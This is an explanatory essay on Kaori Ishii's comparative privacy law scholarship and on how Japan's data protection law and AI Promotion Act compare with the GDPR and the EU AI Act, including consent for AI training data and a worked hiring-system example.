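# Kaori Ishii on the EU AI Act and Japan's approach to regulating AI

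## Ishii's work and the influence of EU data law on Japan, up to 2022

Kaori Ishii is a professor at Chuo University in Tokyo who works on privacy and personal data law. Most of this work compares Japanese law with the law of the European Union, the United States and Canada. The comparison matters for artificial intelligence because Europe and Japan have since chosen different kinds of AI law. The EU AI Act is binding and imposes heavier duties on riskier uses, while Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets policy and principles and carries no penalties. Before either law existed, personal data rules already limited what AI developers could do with information about people, and Japan had spent years bringing its rules closer to Europe's.

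### Career and advisory posts

In *プライバシー権の本質を探り、個人情報保護法制のあり方を明らかにする*, a profile on Chuo University's website, Ishii recalls practising at a law firm, then moving to a company's legal department and starting to work on personal information law there, at about the time Japan passed its first such law to cover private business. Ishii then enrolled at Chuo's graduate school while working, and received a doctorate in 2007 after researching how the right to privacy developed, mainly in Europe and the United States, and led to data protection statutes. Ishii went on to work at the Institute of Information Security and the University of Tsukuba, and spent a year as a visiting professor at Ryerson University in Toronto, before becoming a professor at Chuo in April 2019. According to Chuo University (2025), Ishii has been dean of the Faculty of Global Informatics since November 2025.

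A 2017 book, whose title translates as "The Present and Future of the Personal Information Protection Law", placed Japan's law in the context of worldwide trends. Ishii (2020), *EUデータ保護法* ("EU Data Protection Law"), surveyed the European law for Japanese readers. Ishii writes in the preface that Japanese scholars of information law have two jobs, to report foreign law accurately at home and to explain Japanese law abroad, and that the book is meant to do the first.

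Ishii also advises the government. The Chuo profile lists an expert post at Japan's privacy regulator since April 2023 (May, according to the university's research database) and seats on advisory councils at the communications and economy ministries. The profile's English version gives the title of the regulator post as "Commissioner", but the Japanese term, 専門委員, means an expert member, an advisory role. Ishii therefore comments on the origins of Japanese policy as a participant who is well informed but not quite detached.

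### The laws and the terms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Regulators can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating it. Japan's counterpart is the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), which parliament passed in 2003 and has amended several times since. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) enforces the APPI.

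Soft law means guidelines and codes that have no legal force but that organisations still face pressure to follow. Risk-based regulation sets stricter duties for uses that could do more harm, as the EU AI Act does. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules abroad, which can happen when foreign firms adopt the rules to sell in Europe or when foreign governments copy them into their own law.

### From the Benesse leak to the adequacy decision

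Japan came to data protection more than twenty years after Europe and the United States, according to Ishii (2019), *個人情報の不正取得・漏えいに関する法制度及び運用状況の各国比較*, a report on a four-year research grant. Enforcement was also weak, as ministers had issued recommendations to firms that broke the APPI but never an order or a penalty. In July 2014 news broke that the education company Benesse had lost about 35 million customer records. A former temporary worker at a contractor had copied them to a smartphone and sold them to three list brokers. Police arrested the worker under unfair competition law; the APPI had no rules for employees who leak data or for the brokers who buy it.

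Parliament amended the APPI the next year, in 2015. The amendment introduced controls on list brokers and an independent regulator, the PPC, but no duty to report data breaches. It also obliged the government to review the law every three years in light of, among other things, international trends in data protection, so foreign law became a regular consideration in Japan. Masao Horibe, a former chair of the PPC and Ishii's doctoral supervisor, highlights this requirement in a foreword to Ishii's 2020 book.

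The movement of data between companies was a stronger influence. Under the GDPR, the European Commission can issue an adequacy decision, a finding that another country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there without further conditions. Japan obtained one on 23 January 2019 and recognised the EU's system in return the same day, after 80 rounds and 300 hours of talks by Horibe's count. Data Protection Report's *European Commission adopts adequacy decision on Japan* (2019) quotes the two sides' joint claim to have created "the world's largest area of safe data transfers".

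The APPI alone was not enough for Japan to obtain an adequacy decision from the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023), written for the first review of the decision, describes the Supplementary Rules that the PPC adopted in June 2018 to address the differences between the two systems. These rules bind any Japanese business receiving personal data from the EU. They widened the category of sensitive personal information and tightened the conditions for sending the data on to a third country. Under the APPI of the time, people had no right to see or object to data that a company planned to delete within six months. The Supplementary Rules gave that right to people whose data came from the EU, so for a while they had stronger rights than people whose data was collected in Japan.

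Japan also gave assurances about police and security agencies' access to European data, and set up a complaints procedure for Europeans under the PPC. Ishii wrote in the 2020 preface that the adequacy process was the first foreign evaluation of Japan's system, and that Japan would have to keep working on its problems to keep the adequacy decision.

### The amendments of 2020 and 2021

Parliament passed the next amendment on 5 June 2020, and it took full effect in April 2022. It ended the six-month exception for everybody, so the PPC revoked the Supplementary Rule on that exception as redundant. Under the amendment, a company that relies on a person's consent to send their data abroad must now tell them which country the data is going to, what data protection law exists there and what the recipient does to protect the data. The EU had negotiated an earlier version of this duty for European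 data only.

European Commission staff welcome the end of the six-month exception as a sign that the adequacy decision brought the two systems closer. They are judging their own institution's work, but the sequence of documents supports their view. Officials wrote rules for European data in talks with the EU, and within a few years those rules became general Japanese law.

Other parts of the 2020 amendment have more mixed origins. The Future of Privacy Forum's *A New Era for Japanese Data Protection* (2021) points out that companies now had to give notice of certain data breaches for the first time. The duty covers breaches that involve sensitive personal information, likely financial loss, a malicious act or more than a thousand people. It resembles a duty in the GDPR, but Ishii learned on research visits to EU institutions that Europe had itself drawn on American law for the idea. The Benesse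 leak had also given Japan its own reasons to require notice.

The amended APPI did not adopt the GDPR's right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, which bears directly on AI. The PPC told the Commission that other changes partly address this gap. People can demand that a company stop using their data when the use is likely to harm their rights or interests, and companies may not use data in ways that could encourage unlawful or unjust acts. According to the PPC, discriminatory profiling can fall under both provisions. These protections depend on showing harm or impropriety, whereas the GDPR right depends on how the decision was made.

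The May 2021 amendment merged three laws, one for private business and two for different kinds of public body, into a single APPI under the PPC's supervision. Nakata (2022), in *個人情報保護法制の一元化*, explains that the merger was partial. Basic definitions became common to both sectors, and public hospitals and universities moved in principle to the private-sector rules, but most other differences between public and private bodies stayed. Some Japanese commentators thought the amendment should have applied the same rules to both sectors, as the EU does, while others praised it for avoiding easy uniformity.

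In 2020 Japan also added a category called pseudonymised personal information, which has separate rules. This raised questions in Brussels, and Japan agreed to a new Supplementary Rule under which the separate rules cover data from the EU only when it is used for statistical purposes.

### Consent and cookies

After both amendments the two systems still differed on when a company needs a person's permission. Ishii, in *Japan*, a February 2024 article for the newsletter *Privacy Laws & Business*, states the Japanese position: the APPI does not require prior consent to the collection of personal information, except for sensitive information, and whether an online identifier such as a cookie counts as personal information depends on the case. (A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a browser so as to recognise it later.)

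Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground before it handles personal data at all. Consent is only one possible ground, and a contract with the person can be another. Where a company does rely on consent, the person must give it freely, for a specific purpose, with the relevant information and by a clear act, and can withdraw it later. Ishii's 2019 article on privacy and competition law, *プライバシー・個人情報保護法の周辺法領域に関する考察*, contrasts this with the APPI, which asks for consent mainly in three situations: using personal information beyond the stated purpose, acquiring sensitive personal information, and disclosing personal information to a third party. The APPI does not define consent, and does not rule out blanket or implied consent.

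In the same article, Ishii analyses a German case that shows why the definition of consent matters. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites with users' Facebook accounts without their consent. Users had to accept the terms to use Facebook, so the authority held that they had not consented freely. It found a breach of the GDPR and treated that breach as an abuse of market power. Facebook was challenging the decision in court when Ishii wrote the article. Ishii asked whether a breach of the APPI's consent duties could likewise lead to a breach of Japanese competition law, and found the question hard to answer, in part because consent means such different things in the two laws.

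The gap between the GDPR and the APPI on cookies has narrowed. The GDPR's definition of personal data mentions online identifiers among the things that can identify a person. The APPI now has an intermediate category, "personally referable information". *オンライン利用者保護規制とデータ利活用*, by the Japanese data policy body JIPDEC, describes this category as covering cookies, device IDs, browsing histories and other information that relates to a person. The APPI regulates such information only when a company passes it to a third party for whom it becomes personal information. Suppose a news site records which articles a browser has opened, without knowing whose browser it is. The APPI does not regulate that record while the site keeps it, but the rules on disclosure apply if the site sends it to a retailer that can match the cookie to a customer account. Ishii's article links the change to privacy violations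 by third-party cookies, so misuse of data was part of the reason for this reform, as it was after the Benesse leak.

### How far this was a Brussels effect

In the Chuo profile, Ishii describes the GDPR as especially strong among the world's data protection laws and writes that Japan has repeatedly amended its own law under its influence. Ishii adds that foreign debates greatly affect Japanese policy, including amendments to the APPI. Both statements describe the second form of the Brussels effect, in which governments copy EU rules. The history of the Supplementary Rules supports them, though Japan was also meeting a condition for the free flow of European data. Some foreign influence comes from outside the EU. Ishii's examples in the profile include a Californian law that voids consent a company obtained through a deceptive interface.

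Ishii had put the point more strongly in the 2019 article, when discussing whether Japan should let the PPC impose administrative fines like those under the GDPR. In its interim report of April 2019, the PPC was cautious and asked whether tougher criminal penalties might be enough. Ishii replied that such fines were possible because the field could not escape strong influence from the GDPR.

In the profile, Ishii writes that even firms with purely domestic business gain from following developments abroad, because it helps them understand what protection they ought to provide. Such firms have no European sales to protect, so the commercial form of the Brussels effect does not apply to them. They can gain early notice of rules that Japan may later adopt, so their interest is a by-product of the government copying foreign rules. Ishii also writes that companies that take privacy seriously go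 beyond legal compliance to win consumers' trust. This voluntary conduct would be part of the Brussels effect only if the companies took the extra measures from EU law for the sake of the European market, and Ishii does not say that they do. Ishii names no companies and gives no figures, so it is unclear from the profile how common such conduct is.

KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, lists "Brussels effect" among the keywords of projects that other scholars led and Ishii took part in. The profile does not use the term.

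### The study of robots and AI

Ishii had by then already compared the law on AI itself, in *Comparative legal study on privacy and personal data protection for robots* (2019), which the journal *AI and Society* first published online in August 2017. The study deals with robots equipped with AI. Ishii identified the technology's benefits and risks, reviewed the law and policy debates in the EU, the United States, Canada and Japan, and examined Privacy by Design, an approach from Ontario in which engineers build privacy protection into a system from the start. The risks included profiling, discriminatory decisions, a lack of transparency and obstacles to consent. Machine learning made them harder to handle because its results are unpredictable, and Ishii found that the law in all four places had only partly addressed them.

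Ishii's first recommendation was Privacy by Design, as "the most flexible, soft-legal, and preferable approach" to AI. Ishii also called for technical measures that adapt to a person's choices as the context changes, and for more work on opaque algorithms and differential privacy, a mathematical method of limiting what published results reveal about any individual. If AI surpassed human intelligence, a kill switch would be the last resort for preserving individual choice.

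This is the clearest statement of a preference for soft law in Ishii's early work on AI, made before the GDPR applied and well before either AI law. It does not mean Ishii completely opposed the European approach, since Article 25 of the GDPR makes data protection by design a legal duty.

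## Generative AI and consent for training data, 2023 to 2026

On 2 June 2023 the PPC published two notices about generative AI, which writes text or makes images after training on very large amounts of data. One was for organisations that use such services. According to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, a business that types personal information into a chatbot must check that this fits the purpose for which it holds the information. The business may breach the APPI if it enters personal data without the person's consent and the provider uses the data for anything beyond answering the prompt.

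The other notice went to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. The PPC told OpenAI not to acquire sensitive personal information about anyone, user or not, without prior consent, unless one of the APPI's exceptions applied. It also asked the company to take four steps when collecting training data, which Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues (2026), in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI*, a law firm newsletter, set out:

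1. Take measures to keep sensitive personal information out of the data.
2. Reduce whatever has got in, as soon as possible after collection.
3. If some still turns up, delete it or make the person unidentifiable before turning the data into a training set.
4. Stop collecting such information from a particular site or third party if the person concerned or the PPC asks, unless there is a good reason to refuse.

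The notice was guidance, not an order, and Baker McKenzie knew of no enforcement action over AI by the PPC as of January 2025.

In the Chuo profile, Ishii comments on the same services, naming ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard, and writes that providers should not acquire people's secrets and are responsible for explaining how they handle data. The PPC's position is similar but concerns sensitive personal information, a legal category that leaves out many secrets, such as a debt or an affair, and includes some public facts, such as a conviction reported in a newspaper. Ishii does not say whether either duty already exists in law, but writes that companies need to deal with the legal and ethical problems of AI if they want users' trust and wide adoption.

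### One web page under two laws

Suppose a developer's crawler, a program that automatically copies web pages, saves a public page stating that a named person has cancer. The developer wants the page only as one of billions of examples of written language.

Kurita's 2025 article on copyright and data protection in machine learning, *AI・機械学習と個人の権利*, explains how Japan's APPI applies to crawling. Crawling a page generally counts as "acquisition" under the Act, though reading it on a screen does not. Acquiring ordinary personal information, such as a person's name and job, requires no consent, and Article 20(1) forbids only deception and other improper means. Kurita thinks ordinary crawling is not improper, even when the crawler ignores a robots.txt file listing pages the website's owner does not want crawled. The owner is often not the person the page describes, and may be blocking crawlers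 for reasons unrelated to privacy. Ryoji Mori takes a somewhat stricter view in a commentary on the APPI that Ishii co-edits, writing that it is probably improper to collect information without disclosing the fact when disclosure would be easy.

The illness, however, is medical history, which is sensitive personal information. Article 20(2) requires the person's prior consent, with exceptions that depend largely on who published the information. The developer needs no consent if the patient put it online or a news organisation published it as news. If a relative or a stranger on a forum posted it, the developer needs consent and will almost certainly not have it.

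The PPC's four steps do not solve this problem. Kurita points out that no provision of the APPI makes them an exception to Article 20(2), so a developer could follow all four and still have acquired the information unlawfully. The steps on cleaning up after collection presuppose that some sensitive information will be collected. Some Japanese lawyers read the notice as a hint that the PPC will not act against developers who comply. Another compares the situation to misdelivered post, which the recipient does not "acquire" if they throw it away at once. Kurita objects that the developer went looking for the data and that the PPC did not insist that OpenAI throw it away, but finds the comparison useful for grounding part of the notice in Article 20(2). Kurita also defends the notice as a kind of soft law that developers can actually follow.

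Under Article 6 of the GDPR, the developer needs a legal ground to use even a person's name from a web page, no matter who published the page. The usual ground for web scraping is legitimate interests. The developer must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that training an AI model can pass this test, depending on the case. The Board gave weight to whether people could reasonably expect the use, and to safeguards such as respecting robots.txt and letting people opt out.

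Legitimate interests alone do not permit a company to use the information about the illness, because Article 9 prohibits the handling of health data unless a further exception applies. The two most relevant exceptions are explicit consent and the person having "manifestly" made the data public. The Board did not analyse Article 9 in detail in the opinion, but it cited a strict ruling by the EU's Court of Justice from July 2023, which arose from Facebook's challenge to the German competition decision that Ishii had analysed in 2019. Under that ruling, if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies.

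| Who published the illness | APPI, Article 20(2) | GDPR, Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | No consent needed | No consent needed if the patient clearly meant the public to see it |
| A newspaper, as news | No consent needed | Explicit consent needed, unless another exception applies |
| A relative or a forum user | Consent needed | Explicit consent needed, unless another exception applies |

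The laws therefore differ mainly on the newspaper report, and on the ordinary personal data on all three pages, for which only the GDPR requires a legal ground. They treat the relative's post the same way, and on that point neither is realistic for a developer that collects billions of pages and cannot tell in advance which ones mention somebody's health.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remains in AI training sets despite the developer's efforts. The exception was part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove what they find. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the system's output. The European Parliament and the Council had to approve the proposal before it could change the answers in the table.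 The proposal closely resembles what the PPC had asked of OpenAI two years earlier, perhaps only because both institutions faced the same technical problem.

Kurita and the Board also differ over the finished model. Kurita follows the common Japanese view that a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, are not personal information as long as they no longer correspond to particular people. The Board was more sceptical, holding that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

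### Ishii's part in the review of the APPI

The PPC began its next three-yearly review of the APPI in November 2023. After the PPC published an interim report in June 2024, business groups responded that it should first settle more basic questions, such as what the law is meant to protect. The PPC's secretariat then heard from 11 experts and 17 organisations in November and December 2024, including Ishii on 22 November.

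The PPC summarized the hearings without attributing opinions to individual speakers. The secretariat had asked them about four risks: companies evaluating people and treating them accordingly, companies using data to approach people directly, others learning what people want to keep secret, and people losing control of their own data. Most speakers thought the law should address all four in a balanced way. Some thought loss of control was a different kind of risk because it concerns a person's right to decide rather than a company's conduct. Speakers broadly agreed that individuals have too little knowledge and bargaining power to supervise companies through consent.

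Most speakers said that generative AI developers did not need to involve the people whose data they trained on, since training produces parameters and has no direct effect on any individual. A minority wanted people to have a say in whether developers train on their information. AI specialists answered that a few refusals would barely change a model, and that finding and deleting everything about one person in a training set is extremely hard. They thought controlling the model's output was more realistic.

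Ishii was also one of eight experts who, along with 22 organisations, had sent written opinions by 16 April 2025. The PPC's summary of the written opinions is much longer and more argumentative, but it too leaves out who said what. The two summaries show that the PPC consulted Ishii twice, but not what Ishii recommended on consent, AI development, individual control or enforcement. The remark about secrets in the Chuo profile suggests concern about the third risk the secretariat identified. Any position on the PPC's proposal inferred from that remark would be a guess, because the proposal depended on the exact conditions for using data without consent.

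### The proposal to drop consent for statistics

The PPC wanted to require consent only where the use of data could affect the person directly. Under the approach described in its February 2025 slides, a company could collect sensitive personal information that is already public, and could pass personal data to another company, without consent, provided that the data served only to produce statistics or similar general results. The PPC counted some AI development as statistics. The companies involved would have to publish their names and what they were producing. A company supplying data to another would need a written agreement with it that the data was for statistics only. The recipient could not use the data for anything else or pass it on.

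Kurita makes the strongest case for an exemption of this kind, although the article proposes a slightly different one. To comply with Article 20(2) as it stands, a developer would have to judge whether each item on the web is sensitive, work out whom it concerns, find that person and ask for consent. At web scale the cost would be prohibitive. The developer could instead leave out every doubtful item, but the training set would then be smaller and less representative, and Kurita expects a model trained on it to make more false statements. People would also gain little from being asked, because somebody who receives endless detailed consent forms stops reading them and consent becomes a formality. Kurita also argues that most of the harm people fear, such as profiling and manipulative advertising, happens when somebody uses a system, and that the law can deal with it at that stage.

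Kurita would prefer to turn the PPC's four steps into more specific legal duties and exempt developers who fulfil them. Kurita thinks a general exception for legitimate interests, like the one in the GDPR, would be too vague to guide developers.

The cost argument is convincing for the cancer page, but it does not justify the other half of the PPC's proposal, the transfer of data between companies. A hospital that wants to give patient records to an AI developer knows who its patients are and how to reach them. Kurita accepts the principle behind this objection and concludes that the law should support individual choice where it is reasonable to expect a developer to ask permission. Transfers without consent need another justification, such as the value of combining data from many sources or the low risk to individuals.

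In the written opinions, one respondent objected strongly on this point. The respondent argued that doctors must already follow strict rules when they use medical records to treat patients, so it would be inconsistent to let named records go to other companies without consent merely because the end product is statistical. They also asked who would check that the results no longer related to individuals, and feared that patients would lose trust in their doctors. Another respondent doubted that duties on the recipient were enough, since a company that never meant to keep its promises could also sign the agreement, and called for outside certification of recipients.

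Developers worried, conversely, that the exemption would be useless if any trace of personal information left in a model disqualified them, since it may be impossible to remove every trace. The same technical problem made the European Data Protection Board cautious about calling models anonymous.

The PPC was also criticized for moving quickly to relax consent while leaving profiling for later. The argument was that if people should have a say when data use affects them directly, profiling should get stricter rules because it has such effects. This seems logically right, and many speakers at the hearings had also asked for rules on profiling.

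Supporters of wider exceptions cited the GDPR's legitimate interests ground as a model. Critics replied that the GDPR also gives people a right to object, and that Japan would be adopting the exception without that protection. One submission argued that Japan should not tighten the APPI just to match foreign law. The European example was still influential in this debate, but it was no longer a clear argument for stricter rules, as it had been during the adequacy talks.

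### The 2026 policy and bill

The PPC's policy of 9 January 2026 kept the exemption and added a surcharge, a payment that the PPC can order without a criminal trial. It would apply to breaches of the exemption's conditions, improper acquisition and certain other serious violations, but only if the case involved more than 1,000 people, the harm was more than minor and the company had failed to take proper care. The PPC reasoned that orders and criminal penalties do not sufficiently deter companies that make money from misusing data on a large scale.

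The surcharge partly supports Ishii's 2019 view that the GDPR's influence made administrative fines possible in Japan, but it is far milder than a GDPR fine. It equals what the company gained from the violation, while a GDPR fine can exceed that gain. A company that expects the PPC to catch it only some of the time could therefore still profit from violations.

The PPC also dropped its plan to let consumer organisations sue for injunctions and compensation, citing unresolved questions about how such lawsuits fit with the APPI. Several of the written opinions had treated surcharges and group actions as conditions for relaxing consent, and one called the three an inseparable package. Business groups had strongly opposed both surcharges and group actions. The policy kept the relaxation of consent and the surcharges, but contained no general rule on profiling.

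The cabinet approved a bill on 7 April 2026 for the Diet, Japan's parliament, to consider. Watanabe and colleagues analysed it the following month, when it was still a bill. The bill defines the exempt activity as extracting elements from a large amount of information and classifying, comparing or otherwise analysing them to produce information about general tendencies rather than individuals. The PPC would decide by regulation which of these activities pose little enough risk to qualify.

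This wording closely follows the definition of "information analysis" in Japan's Copyright Act, which already lets developers train on copyrighted works. The exemption therefore seems to be based more on Japanese copyright law than on the GDPR. Kurita had warned against applying the reasoning behind the copyright rule to personal data. Copyright law permits training because a developer who analyses a novel is not enjoying it as a reader would, so the author loses no sale. That reasoning does not apply to a person's medical history, because the harm from using it is not a lost sale.

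Under the bill's new Article 30-2, the developer in the example could collect the relative's post about the cancer patient without consent if the page was public at the time and the purpose was the exempt kind of analysis. The developer would also have to publish its name and a description of the work, and keep that notice up to date for as long as it held the data. Watanabe and colleagues do not list a right for the patient to object among the conditions, but they expect the PPC's four steps, including the one on requests to stop collecting, to remain a practical guide.

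Watanabe and colleagues think that the first stage of training a language model, when the model learns general patterns from huge amounts of text, would probably qualify, but that adapting a model to one person's tastes or history probably would not. A system that looks up documents about people and uses them in its answers would need a separate legal basis. A developer could not reuse the collected data to build a model for screening job applicants or to target advertising. It is less clear whether the developer could use the data to train the next generation of the same model, or whether selling a model would count as passing the data on if somebody could recover the data from it.

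The duty to publish would provide some of the explanation that Ishii thinks providers should give, depending on how much detail the PPC requires. If a company disclosed only that it trains language models, the patient would learn very little. The exemption is harder to reconcile with Ishii's view that providers should not acquire people's secrets, at least if an illness is still a secret after a relative has posted it online.

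## The EU AI Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act, 2024 to 2026

While Japan was rewriting its rules on training data, Japan and the EU both passed laws on AI itself. Ishii does not appear to have published a direct comparison of the two laws. The closest match by title in KAKEN is a 2025 chapter, in a series on legal issues of the AI era, on understanding national privacy and data protection laws and the prospects for international coordination. Its title refers to privacy law, not AI legislation. Ishii's recorded views on regulating AI come mainly from the 2019 study of robots and the Chuo profile, and they are general enough to fit more than one kind of law.

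To compare the two laws, suppose a software firm in Osaka sells customers in Germany and Japan a system that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Both laws would apply to this case.

### The timetable

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The rules for high-risk systems, such as the Osaka firm's, were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. The Japanese business bulletin *AI活用と規制の綱引き* (ARC WATCHING, 2026) interprets this as a concession to technology companies and the American government. The technical standards meant to help firms comply were also late.

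The European Parliament adopted the amendment in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. Mills (2026) writes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the new date for standalone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, while the Article 50 transparency duties started on 2 August 2026 as planned. Japanese guides from before June can have outdated deadlines. For example, Shigehara's *AI 基本法とソフトローで日本の AI 活用は進むか* (2026) gave August 2026 as the date of full application.

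| Date | EU AI Act | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses | |
| 4 June 2025 | | AI Promotion Act partly in force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models | |
| 1 September 2025 | | AI Promotion Act fully in force |
| 19 December 2025 | | Guidelines under Article 13 of the Act |
| 31 March 2026 | | AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.2 |
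| 14 July 2026 | | Second national AI plan |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties | |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for standalone systems, including hiring | |
| August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | |

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. Raposo considers the Act too demanding and wanted the amendment to ease the high-risk duties themselves. A job applicant might instead be glad that the protections remain but object that they will apply 16 months late.

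### What the Osaka firm must do in Europe

Under Article 2, the Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies when only the system's output is used in the EU. For example, it would apply if a Japanese manufacturer used AI to rank job candidates at its head office in Osaka and sent the shortlist to its German subsidiary. ARC WATCHING's *AI規則で先行するEU、日米の動きは* (2024) warned Japanese firms that the law could reach them even if their AI entered the EU indirectly.

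Annex III of the Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses. The Act exempts minor tasks, such as converting CVs to a standard format, but not systems that profile people. Ranking applicants by their predicted suitability is profiling, so the Osaka firm cannot use the exemption.

From December 2027 the firm will have to manage the system's risks for as long as it is on the market. The firm must use training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, and check that data for bias. It must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give employers usable instructions and design the system so that a person can oversee and overrule it. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that they are using it.

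Before selling the system, the firm must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the Act's requirements. For hiring systems, the firm does this itself. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark, registers the system in an EU database and appoints a representative in the EU. Once official European standards exist, regulators will presume that a system that follows them meets the requirements they cover. The EU's approach is less intrusive than the phrase "conformity assessment" suggests, because it relies on the firm's honesty at the start and on regulators catching problems later.

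Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. The maximum for banned uses is 35 million euros or 7%. Banned uses include inferring people's emotions in the workplace, and the Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment, so the Osaka firm could not add a feature that judges applicants' moods in video interviews.

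The Korean news report *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만* (Song, 2026) cites an estimate that compliance costs 29,300 euros per system a year. This would be a minor expense for a large company but might matter to a start-up with several high-risk products.

### Where the AI Act meets the GDPR

Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR in force alongside the AI Act. A system that passes its conformity assessment can still be unlawful if the employer has no legal ground for handling the CVs, or if the firm reuses them for something else. German applicants' data can go to Osaka under the adequacy decision, and the PPC's Supplementary Rules then apply to it.

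The GDPR also restricts solely automated decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores for banks. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to the Osaka firm if recruiters rejected everyone below a certain rank. Human oversight would help only if the recruiter really considered the applications and sometimes disagreed with the system. The APPI has no equivalent right, so a rejected applicant in Tokyo could not make this argument under Japanese law.

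The AI Act and the GDPR could conflict on bias. The firm may need to know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority to find out whether the system disadvantages them, but the GDPR generally prohibits handling data on ethnic origin. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, in its 2024 wording, resolves this by letting providers of high-risk systems use such data when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. The firm must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. Sex and age are not among the GDPR's special categories of data, so testing for bias against women or older applicants does not need this permission. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the permission beyond high-risk systems.

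Article 27 requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, along with certain uses in credit and insurance. A city council that bought the Osaka firm's system would have to do the assessment, but a private car maker would not. If the GDPR already requires the council to assess the risks to personal data, Article 27 lets it build on that work and add whatever is missing, such as how people will oversee the system and where applicants can complain.

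Until the high-risk rules start, the GDPR and European discrimination law will provide most of the binding protection for job applicants. The difference between Europe and Japan is smaller until then, because in December 2026 neither AI law yet imposes detailed duties for CV-ranking systems.

### What the firm must do in Japan

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. According to *日本の AI 法制* (One Asia Lawyers, 2026), the Act has 28 articles, and in effect only Article 7 is aimed at companies. Under that article, companies that use AI should try to make their business more efficient and create new industries by using the technology actively. They must also cooperate with national and local government policy, but there is no penalty for refusing.

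Japan's Act places more duties on the government than on firms. It created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and all cabinet ministers belong to, and requires a national AI plan. According to Legal 500, the government can also collect information, carry out research, give guidance and ask for cooperation. If the Osaka firm's system unfairly rejected women, officials could investigate and advise the firm, but could not use this Act to fine it or stop sales. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, parliamentary debates suggest that the Act also applies to foreign firms, so a German competitor selling in Tokyo would have the same light duties.

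Two sets of guidelines go into more detail than the Act. Under Article 13 of the Act, the AI Strategic Headquarters adopted guidelines in December 2025 on the proper development and use of AI. The AI Guidelines for Business, from April 2024, give developers, providers and business users practical advice on subjects such as safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. One Asia Lawyers warns companies against ignoring AI rules because the Act is so thin, as the two sets of guidelines set the practical standard of conduct. That seems right for a firm selling to large employers, who may write the guidelines into their contracts, but a firm whose customers do not ask about them has much less reason to follow them.

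In *Overview of Japan's AI Governance*, Gujima (2025) describes the Japanese approach as a hybrid of soft law and existing legislation. For the Osaka firm, only the existing legislation has legal force. The Employment Security Act restricts what information recruiters may collect about job seekers, and ministry guidelines under the Act generally rule out collecting details such as family origin and beliefs. Equal opportunity law prohibits sex discrimination in hiring, but its rules on indirect discrimination cover only a few listed practices, such as requirements for height or willingness to relocate. A model that lowered women's scores because of career breaks might not fall under any of them.

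The APPI also applies, and Japan has already used it in a similar case. In 2019 the company behind the job site Rikunabi sold employers scores predicting which students would turn down a job offer. The PPC issued a formal recommendation after finding that the company had shared thousands of students' data without proper consent. The labour authorities intervened too.

A further APPI amendment, which includes the consent exemption for statistics, passed on 10 July 2026. It bars contractors from handling personal data beyond the work they were hired to do, a new duty that the PPC explains in its paper of 1 October 2026. The Osaka firm would be a contractor if employers sent it CVs to rank, so it could not simply keep the CVs to develop another product. The amendment also frees some contractors from most APPI duties, but only if they leave every decision about the method to the client, as in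 the PPC's example of data entry. A firm that designs its own ranking model probably makes too many decisions to qualify.

Enforcement has been the weaker part of this system. In BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), the legal scholar Katsuya Uga says the PPC rarely issued orders because the conditions were too strict, and had used its emergency power only once in about twenty years. The amendment relaxed those conditions. Uga welcomes this but would also have let the PPC issue orders without first making a recommendation.

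### The Brussels effect on Japanese firms

The AI Promotion Act shows little sign that Japan copied the EU AI Act. In the law firm briefing *日本初の「AI 法」が成立*, Yagura, Albagli and colleagues (2026) describe the Japanese law as a continuation of Japan's earlier soft-law policy. By contrast, Japan adopted several European data protection rules after the adequacy talks. No comparable deal was available for AI, so Japan had less to gain from copying the EU.

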